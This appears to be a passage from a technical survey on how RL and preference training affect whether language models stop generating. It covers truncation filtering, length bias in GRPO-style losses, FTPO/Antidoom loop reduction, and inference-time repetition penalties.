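Filtering also creates a bad incentive for individual answers. In the example, where the average reward is 0, an answer with a 20% chance of being correct has an expected advantage of −0.6 if it finishes and 0 if it runs into the limit. Finishing has the higher expected advantage only if the chance of being correct is above 50%. With the plain penalty, any chance above zero is enough. Masked tokens have no gradient, so filtering can't directly reinforce running into the limit. But when training makes the model less likely to end after a wrong answer, it makes the model more likely to continue from that point. These results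 ignore clipping and any weighting by length.

### Open-R1's experience

Open-R1 was Hugging Face's open attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning training. *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (lewtun, 2025) logs the project's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. With plain GRPO, answer lengths increased sharply midway through training. The team suspected that truncated answers were the cause, so it added a filter for answers without an EOS token.

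Runs that updated the model four times on each batch had been unstable but became mostly stable with the filter. By 11 April, lewtun was calling filtering "essential to stability". But the model still sometimes failed to end its answers. On a puzzle about dwarves and teacups, it reasoned normally through four steps, but its conclusion turned into a long chain of unrelated words joined by hyphens. With four updates per batch, the share of truncated answers rose to about 10% before declining.

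A second problem appeared in a run with filtering. Rewards kept rising during training, but scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 improved at first and then fell. kalomaze suspects that the filter caused the decline, because harder problems need longer reasoning and removing the longest answers should make a model worse at them. kalomaze concedes that there are too many other possible causes to prove this.

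Open-R1's tests suggest that the training data contributed to the decline. Removing the easiest problems reduced it, and with DAPO's mathematics problems, training rewards and benchmark scores rose together. kalomaze also quotes the team's later finding that the collapse went away when they raised the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128, but to kalomaze, the plots seemed to show one run at 128 still heading for collapse. The log through 11 April has no matched run without the filter, so it doesn't show how the filter affected the benchmarks.

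The endless teacup answer fits kalomaze's argument, since it earned no reward and the mask removed any penalty. But answer lengths had already grown sharply without the filter, so filtering didn't create the problem. Filtering made training stable enough to continue, though it didn't teach the model to stop in every case.

### Filtering at different length limits

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested filtering under several length limits, training the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Filtering clearly improved accuracy with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but most of the benefit disappeared with a limit of 20,000. Compared with runs that didn't filter, answers were shorter at the lower limit and longer at the higher one.

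They attribute this to the kinds of answers that reach each limit. At 20,000 tokens, truncated answers are often repetitive or never-ending, so the filter mostly removes useless text. At 8,000, it removes more answers that are long but properly reasoned.

To identify repetitive truncated answers, they searched backwards from the point of truncation for repeated text and flagged answers whose repetition exceeded a threshold. The repeat ratio is the number of flagged answers divided by the number of truncated ones. They plot this ratio but don't state its values. When they trained the chat model without filtering, the ratio gradually rose, which they interpret as a decline in the model's ability to produce EOS at the right place. With filtering, the ratio was much lower and stayed low throughout training.

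The drop in the ratio of loops to truncated answers is the best evidence that filtering can help a model stop, and it seems to contradict kalomaze. But the ratio can also fall because more ordinary answers hit the limit. For example, if 10 of 20 truncated answers are loops, the ratio is 50%. If filtering lengthens other answers so that 50 are truncated, the same 10 loops give a ratio of 20%. Filtering did lengthen answers at the higher limit. The share of loops among all answers would be a better measure.

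Another possible explanation is how the answers were scored. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes gave the correct result and then kept writing aimlessly until the limit, yet the grading program still gave these answers the full reward. Training then reinforces the failure to stop. If the fourth answer in the earlier example had run on like this after a correct result, a grader that checks only the result would give it a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.58. Filtering would change the advantage to 0, and DAPO's soft penalty would change it to about −0.17. Filtering can therefore improve stopping compared with rewarding runaway answers, but weaken it compared with penalizing them.

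Their explanation for the shorter answers at the 8,000-token limit is less convincing. They say that removing long answers encourages the model to be concise, but long answers that fail already have a negative advantage, so removing them should weaken the incentive to be brief. The result would make more sense if many of the removed answers had earned a reward.

The method they recommend, Lite PPO, omits filtering. It outperformed GRPO and DAPO on the models they tested, but it also differs from DAPO in several other ways.

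### Longer answers under filtering

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared the remedies by training Qwen2.5-3B with several versions of DAPO on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle task. Filtering produced the longest answers, probably because, as the paper notes, overlong answers were no longer penalized. The soft penalty produced the shortest. Neither remedy improved accuracy, and the paper suggests that the short answers limited the model's exploration.

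Their settings put the soft penalty at a disadvantage. The limit was 3,072 tokens and the penalty interval 2,048, so by DAPO's formula the penalty began at 1,024 tokens, a third of the way to the limit. In DAPO's own runs it began four-fifths of the way. He and colleagues also gave wrong answers a reward of 0 instead of −1. If the maximum penalty was still 1, a correct answer near the limit earned no more than a short wrong one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a soft penalty that begins late.

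Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with various length penalties and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. Compared with no penalty, the best penalty raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 19.5% to 24.7% and cut its average answer length from over 12,000 tokens to about 6,600.

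Nohara and colleagues also tried GFPO, a related method whose developers had reported that it shortened answers. For each problem, GFPO samples a group of answers, keeps the shortest and masks the rest. They kept 8 of 16 answers and tested the method on two small models, but answers grew longer than under DAPO with no length penalty, especially late in training. GFPO seemed to shorten answers at first because the software logged the average length only after discarding the long ones.

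They hypothesize that the filter prevents the model from learning from long wrong answers. The earlier derivation supports this, because GFPO calculates advantages from the remaining answers alone, which removes even the weak pressure that DAPO's filter retains. But they didn't test this explanation separately. GFPO also removes half of all answers, whether or not they are truncated, so the result applies only partly to overlong filtering.

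### How GRPO goes easy on long wrong answers

Even when truncated answers stay in the loss, the original version of GRPO punishes long failures weakly. It averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers, so each token's push is the advantage divided by the answer's length:

| Wrong answer, advantage −1 | Push on each token |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | −0.002 |
| 20,000 tokens | −0.00005 |

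Each token of the longer answer gets an update 40 times weaker. This is equivalent to dividing the whole answer's advantage by its length, so the model is penalized less for a wrong answer when that answer is longer. Among correct answers, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly.

Yu and colleagues observed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. They say GRPO's way of averaging the loss fails to suppress these patterns and leads to an unhealthy growth in answer length. DAPO therefore averages the loss over all tokens together, so that every token with the same advantage affects the update equally. This raised the AIME score by only one point, but they say it made training more stable.

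Hugging Face notes in its documentation that some length bias remains, because a long answer increases the total by which the trainer divides. The four answers in the earlier example total 52,912 tokens. If the truncated one had stopped at 8,000, the total would be 40,432. The extra 12,480 tokens therefore reduce every token's weight in the update by about 24%. This effect is tiny when the trainer divides by the total for a whole batch of hundreds or thousands of answers.

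*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a correction, Dr. GRPO, which removes the bias completely by dividing by a constant, usually the maximum length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The paper reports that Dr. GRPO uses tokens more efficiently.

This correction gives long answers their full weight, which also makes updates noisier. He et al. show that the random noise in an answer's gradient grows roughly in proportion to its length. Averaged over four combinations of task and model size, accuracy was 68.0% with GRPO's averaging, 67.2% with DAPO's and 66.2% with Dr. GRPO's. Their method, VL Norm, reached 69.1%.

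The VL Norm paper describes the method as unbiased, but its proof treats answer lengths as fixed, although they depend on what the model writes. At the default setting, VL Norm weights the answers within a group in the same proportions as GRPO does, so a long wrong answer is still penalized less per token than a short wrong one.

The effect of this bias depends on the model. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's averaging, its wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones and training was unstable. A 1.5B model that had already learned to write long reasoning trained stably with the same method. Its answers to the same problem varied much less in length, so dividing by length made less difference.

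Liu, Liu and colleagues likewise found that averaging over all tokens helped base models, while chat models usually did better with GRPO's original averaging.

### Why GSPO shortens answers

Dividing by length doesn't always lengthen answers. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 method for stabilizing the training of large models, also divides by length. But it limits how far each update can change the probability of a whole answer, while GRPO limits the change for each token. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model for text and images with each method, keeping all other settings the same. Answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

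They trace this to the balance between correct and wrong answers in the update. If an answer's probability has already changed too much, GSPO drops the whole answer from the update. The upper limit, which stops correct answers from becoming too likely, is usually looser than the lower limit for wrong ones. GSPO therefore drops more wrong answers than correct ones, and the correct ones dominate the update. Dividing by length then favours the shorter correct answers. In GRPO, correct and wrong answers are more nearly balanced, so this bias toward short answers has less effect.

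By the same logic, answers should get shorter during training if the model is usually right and longer if it is usually wrong. The loss formula, as well as better reasoning, can therefore increase average length.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. Each cell gives the result for GSPO, then for LUSPO:

| Model | Average length (tokens) | AIME 2024 |
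|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 / 3,940 | 11.8% / 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 / 11,014 | 76.7% / 83.6% |

Longer answers came with higher accuracy in this study, whereas Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy can fall when answers grow too long. The findings are compatible if GSPO had made these models' answers shorter than the most accurate length. Liu, Yin and colleagues also kept a soft penalty of up to 0.3 near the length limit, so overlong answers were still penalized after the length bias was removed. They don't report how many answers were truncated.

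### Defaults in TRL and verl

TRL and verl no longer use GRPO's original averaging by default. TRL's default loss type, "dapo", divides by the number of tokens in the batch, and verl's default, "token-mean", also averages over all tokens. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* shows that TRL users who want the original averaging have to select "grpo" explicitly, and Hugging Face marks that option as not recommended.

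TRL and verl differ on filtering truncated answers. TRL's `mask_truncated_completions` option is off by default, although Hugging Face recommends it for stability. A truncated answer therefore normally stays in the loss with whatever score the user's reward function gives it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* tells users to turn the option on to reproduce DAPO, but verl's DAPO recipe has only the soft penalty. Developers who follow the DAPO instructions for TRL will therefore treat truncated answers differently from those who follow verl's.

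kalomaze adds that many public versions of DAPO leave out the soft penalty. If such a version still filters, nothing in training directly punishes an answer for failing to stop.

### Conditions that could reconcile the results

Whether training should penalize a truncated answer depends first on how the answer would have continued. Nohara and colleagues tested their 1.5B models with limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and the truncation rate was barely lower at the higher limit. Most answers that ran past 32,000 tokens therefore also ran past 64,000. The reasoning in such answers has probably gone wrong, so penalizing them is reasonable. A limit of 8,000 tokens on hard problems is more likely to cut off sound reasoning, and Liu, Liu and colleagues found that filtering out truncated answers helped most at that limit.

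Developers can run the same check during training by letting a sample of truncated answers continue to twice the length limit. If many of them finish correctly, raising the limit or filtering out truncated answers makes sense. If most are still unfinished, a penalty correctly teaches the model that such answers run too long.

The results also depend on how truncated answers would be scored without filtering. Filtering removes noise if they would get a harsh penalty, and it removes a harmful reward if the grader accepts a correct result followed by endless text. Filtering has less to improve where a well-placed soft penalty already discourages long answers, which fits verl's results.

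Filtering out truncated answers also makes training more stable. Open-R1 needed filtering most when it updated the model several times on each batch, because a few very long failures could then do a lot of damage before the model sampled new answers. But the model can still produce runaway answers in a stable run. TRL logs the share of truncated answers, so a developer can see whether a model trained with filtering is learning to stop.

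## Preference pairs that train a model out of endless repetition

Preference training can remove repetitive loops if the pairs target them, although some DPO runs have left models stuck in loops. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Antidoom, a method that trains on one position per pair, the token that begins the loop. On an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, a small reasoning model, Antidoom cut the share of answers with loops from 10.2% to 1.4% on hard mathematics and coding problems.

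### Finding the token that begins a loop

Liquid AI's software generates answers at low temperature to prompts that tend to cause loops. It flags an answer if a passage repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. The rejected token is the one that begins the passage's second occurrence. The chosen tokens are up to 20 alternatives that the model ranked highly at that position. The software stops after collecting 20,000 pairs.

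Liquid AI thinks loops begin when a model is stuck on a problem and falls back on words that training has made too likely. In the LFM2.5 model, "the" began 11.4% of the loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. These figures are weak evidence without a count of how often each word occurs outside loops, since "the" is common everywhere. Liquid AI drops some of the preference pairs that involve these frequent tokens, because suppressing those tokens too strongly harms reasoning.

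Once a loop is established, the repeated tokens have probabilities so close to 1 that even sampling at a higher temperature rarely breaks it. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) links this persistence to a "V-shaped" pattern in the model's attention to earlier text, and finds that a surge of reflective sentences typically precedes a loop. Antidoom therefore acts at a point where other tokens still have a realistic chance of being sampled.

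### The loss for one pair

The training objective, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), comes from Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, who developed it to remove overused phrases from fiction. It works directly on logits. For each chosen token c, let Δ_c be its logit minus the rejected token's logit. With their default margin of 2, the main term is a weighted average over the chosen tokens of

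log( 1 + e^(2 − Δ_c) ), with weight (2 − Δ_c) / 2, kept between 0 and 1

A chosen token stops contributing to the loss once its logit is 2 above the rejected token's. Two penalties keep the model close to the reference model. One is 0.05 times the mean squared change in the chosen and rejected logits, ignoring the first 0.5 of each change. The other is 0.4 times the mean squared change in all other logits.

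Suppose a model has just checked a result and is about to begin the same check again with "Wait". The table shows a possible effect of training, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary:

| Next token | Role | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | Rejected | 10 → 7 | 0.70 → 0.07 |
| "Therefore" | Chosen | 9 → 9.5 | 0.26 → 0.80 |
| "Let" | Chosen | 7 → 7.5 | 0.03 → 0.11 |
| EOS | Neither | 6 → 6 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

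Before training, the logits of the chosen tokens are 1 and 3 below that of "Wait", so the main term is the average of 3.05 and 5.01, or 4.03. After training, the logit of "Therefore" is 2.5 above that of "Wait", so it no longer counts towards the main term. The logit of "Let" is only 0.5 above and contributes 1.70. The large drop in the logit of "Wait" adds a penalty of 0.10, for a total of about 1.81. Shifting every other logit in the vocabulary by 0.5 would add the same penalty as that drop.

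The cut-off at the margin is essential to FTPO. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled it in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the model's writing score fell from 68 to 20 and its output collapsed into single repeated words. DPO, which has no such cut-off, lowered the writing score by 5 to 13 points when used with the same single-token pairs, while FTPO changed it by at most about one point. Those pairs targeted overused phrases, so the comparison doesn't show how DPO would perform with pairs that target loops.

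### What happened to the benchmark scores

Liquid AI also trained Qwen3.5-4B, whose loop rate fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Both models scored higher on benchmarks afterwards, with the largest gains at low temperatures. Before training, the LFM2.5 model did better at higher temperatures, where it looped less. After training, both models did best with nearly greedy decoding.

Liquid AI attributes the gains entirely to the reduction in loops, since the pairs don't teach the model mathematics or programming. This is plausible, but the training also changes which reasoning step the model takes next. Comparing scores before and after training on problems where the original model didn't loop would show whether that change also affects performance.

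Liquid AI stops training when the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones in 35% of the pairs, because longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. Even when training stops at the right point, it can expose new loops that start with other tokens, so the company sometimes repeats the procedure on the trained model.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, released earlier in 2026, went through a similar stage, followed by reinforcement learning that discouraged heavy use of words such as "Wait". *Jais 3* (2026) reports that an outside team used FTPO between SFT and reinforcement learning on six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

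### Rejecting the whole answer

Developers can also leave the DPO loss unchanged and mark whole looping answers as rejected. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, searched an archive of their models' answers for two faults. A "cycle" repeats until the context is full. A "repetition" contains a passage of more than 20 characters at least seven times, or one of more than 100 characters at least twice in a row. They paired these with clean answers to the same requests, which gave about 40,000 pairs.

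They then kept only pairs in which the model found both answers about as predictable as its own typical output. Looping text is very predictable, so this filter probably removed few loops and mainly screened the chosen answers. The results come from requests that tend to cause loops:

| Model | Pairs | Cycles | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | About 7,000 | 2.19% → 0.42% | 11.7% → 3.55% |
| 29B | About 6,000 | 9.41% → 2.42% | 20.43% → 8.71% |

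Only the cycles are runaway generation. They fell by 81% in the smaller model and 74% in the larger, while repetitions fell by 70% and 57%. Kutalev and Markoff don't give the number of test requests or say whether any of them were also used to make training pairs.

Transcription of scanned pages is a useful test because the correct output has a definite end. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, collected five transcriptions of each page, four from models and one reference, and had a large model score them. Most of their 49,170 pairs may be ordinary comparisons of quality, but they kept looping transcriptions as rejected responses wherever possible. They counted an output as degenerate if it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens and contained repeated text. The benchmark has 496 pages, so the percentages convert to small numbers of pages:

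| Model | Degenerate pages, SFT → DPO | Transcription score, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 → 2 or 3 | 0.928 → 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 → 1 | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 → 5 | 0.904 → 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 → 7 | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 → 20 | 0.640 → 0.654 |

Cardoso and colleagues give two different figures for olmOCR after DPO. Their headline reduction of 87.6% is the drop from eight degenerate pages to one. The changes in the two 7B models could easily be due to chance, but Gemma's could not. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had only three degenerate pages before SFT, so DPO undid only part of the damage SFT had done. The model's transcriptions also got worse.

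*Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) reports the same pattern with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in place of DPO. The average loop count rose from 3.0 to 10.3 after SFT and fell to 2.3 after GRPO. Loop counts don't measure whether the output is complete, though. In one of the paper's examples, the SFT model returned only the page number of a textbook page.

Liquid AI also used preference pairs of whole answers before it developed Antidoom. To train *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, it sampled six answers per prompt. If any looped, it used a looping one as the rejected answer, regardless of quality score. The looping rate fell from 14.98% after SFT to 4.32% after DPO, and then to 0.36% after reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated phrases. None of these whole-answer studies includes a model trained on the same number of pairs without loops, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from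 the looping examples.

### What the pairs teach about stopping

In ordinary preference data, both responses end with EOS. When the rejected response is a runaway answer, only the chosen response does, and the failure to end is part of what makes the rejected response worse. DPO then raises the probability of EOS after the chosen response, with no EOS in the rejected response to oppose the increase. The same imbalance arises by accident when truncation shortens only the rejected response, but here it serves the purpose of the training.

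That push is small if the model already stops reliably after complete answers, so most of the training acts on the repeated text. Apart from a factor shared by all tokens in the pair, DPO pushes a repeated token's logit down by 1 minus the token's probability. If the first repeated token has a probability of 0.7, the push is 0.3. Deep inside the loop, where each token has a probability of 0.999, the push is only 0.001 per token, but it adds up to 4 over 4,000 tokens. Whole-answer DPO can therefore teach a model to leave a loop as well as to avoid entering one. The probability taken from the loop goes mainly to the most likely alternative, which may not be EOS.

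Software that mistakenly appends EOS to every response, including the rejected answer that ran to the length limit, could reverse part of this benefit. DPO would then make the model less likely to stop after a long loop, when stopping is most important.

FTPO doesn't change the EOS logit unless EOS is one of the chosen tokens, a possibility that Liquid AI doesn't discuss. In the example with "Wait", the probability of EOS doubles only because the rejected token has lost probability. Many loops begin in the middle of a model's reasoning, where ending the answer would be wrong. The formula therefore suggests that Antidoom teaches the model to avoid the first token of a loop, and that the model then stops as it had already learned to. Comparing EOS probabilities before and after training would test this, but Liquid AI, Kutalev and Markoff, and Cardoso and colleagues don't report them.

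### New problems and longer limits

The most informative outside test is *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, in which the developer jiguack used FTPO with 5,361 pairs to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for Qwen3.5-9B. On 153 mathematics problems that had not supplied training pairs, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 68.0%, so the improvement carries over to new problems of the same type. An earlier evaluation showed almost the same gain, from 61% to 75%, but it was flawed because 70 of its 100 problems had also supplied training pairs.

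The next table gives results for these 153 problems at two length limits, with and without a repetition penalty during generation. The range shown for 8k covers three versions of the adapter.

| Limit (tokens) | Model | Answers with loops | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | Untrained | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| 8k | Untrained, with penalty | 12.4% | 63.4% |
| 8k | Adapter | 19.6–26.8% | 67.3–68.0% |
| 8k | Adapter, with penalty | 7.2% | 69.9% |
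| 32k | Untrained | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| 32k | Adapter | 34.0% | 86.9% |
| 32k | Adapter, with penalty | 16.3% | 85.0% |

Some loops do return when the model can generate longer outputs. The adapter version tested at both limits removed 60% of the loops at 8k but only 41% at 32k. Both reductions are much smaller than the one Liquid AI reports for Qwen3.5-4B, perhaps because jiguack used about a quarter as many pairs or counted loops more broadly.

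But a loop doesn't always run to the limit. At 32k, 34.0% of the adapter's answers contained a loop and only 8.5% reached the limit. A failure to stop doesn't always lower accuracy, either. In 18 of the 153 problems, the untrained model gave the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until the limit, once repeating the same 228-word cycle 71 times.

A detector that looks for exact repeats also misses loops in which the wording changes. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) suppressed exact loops by editing Gemma 4 models directly, without preference training. The two larger models then often corrected themselves endlessly instead when asked difficult factual questions. Removing a repeated phrase can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, so Antidoom should have the same limit.

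Very small models may also pay more for the cure. In tests on a model with 86 million parameters, Quazim0t0, in *Anti-DEGR ToolKit*, varied the strength of FTPO's penalty on changes to other logits:

| Penalty strength | Answers with loops | Increase in perplexity | Reuse of relevant context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64% | – | 0.076 |
| 3.0 | 52% | −0.1% | 0.075 |
| 1.0 | 24% | 5.8% | 0.010 |
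| 0.4 | 10% | 15.4% | 0.000 |

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. At the setting that removed most loops, the model had also stopped copying useful information from its context. Training against repetition could plausibly cause this, but 90 short generations from one tiny model are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger. Changing only the decoding removed all the loops from the untrained model.

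### Repetition penalties at inference

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have appeared recently. It is applied during generation and requires no training. With jiguack's setting of 1.10, a positive logit is divided by 1.10, so a logit of 20 falls to about 18.2. Suppose every token in a 30-token loop has a logit of 20 and a probability of 0.999, and the penalty affects none of the alternatives. Each token's probability then falls to 0.994, which cuts the chance of completing 100 more copies of the loop from about 5% to one in 100 million. Under greedy decoding, the penalty doesn't change the output in this example, because the loop's tokens are still the most likely.

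The penalty can't distinguish a loop from a number or variable name that the answer has to repeat. In jiguack's 8k test, it removed more loops than the adapter did, but it corrected fewer answers (21 versus 26) and spoiled more (10 versus 5). The two worked best together at that limit. At 32k, adding the penalty to the adapter halved the loops without a statistically significant change in accuracy. Liquid AI calls the penalty a "band-aid", but its model card for *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, which was trained against loops, still recommends a mild penalty of 1.05.

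The repetition penalty can also directly affect when the model stops. It normally makes EOS more likely relative to repeated words, because EOS hasn't yet appeared in the current answer. But if the software also counts tokens from earlier turns, it penalizes the end-of-turn token too, and the model becomes less likely to stop.

A more selective penalty, DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), applies only to a token that would continue a repeated sequence, and grows exponentially with the length of the match. But DRY restarts the match at certain tokens, such as line breaks and quotation marks. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) proves that this caps the penalty on loops full of such tokens. If the penalty is 0.8 × 1.75^(match length − 2) and a loop never has more than five tokens between breaks, the penalty can't exceed 2.45, which is too small to stop the model from choosing a strongly preferred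 token. Such loops are common in structured output. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped on 21% of structured prompts and on none of the prose ones. A corrected version, DRY-C, eliminated loops that run to the limit in five models, with no loss of reasoning accuracy compared with DRY.

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* compares training and decoding methods for fixing three types of repetition found in a deployed system. A presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token already used, resolved one type, while DPO resolved all three. Beam search, which extends several candidate answers in parallel, also resolved all three, but only with a setting that ends the search as soon as enough candidates have produced EOS. Without that setting, the repetition remained significant.
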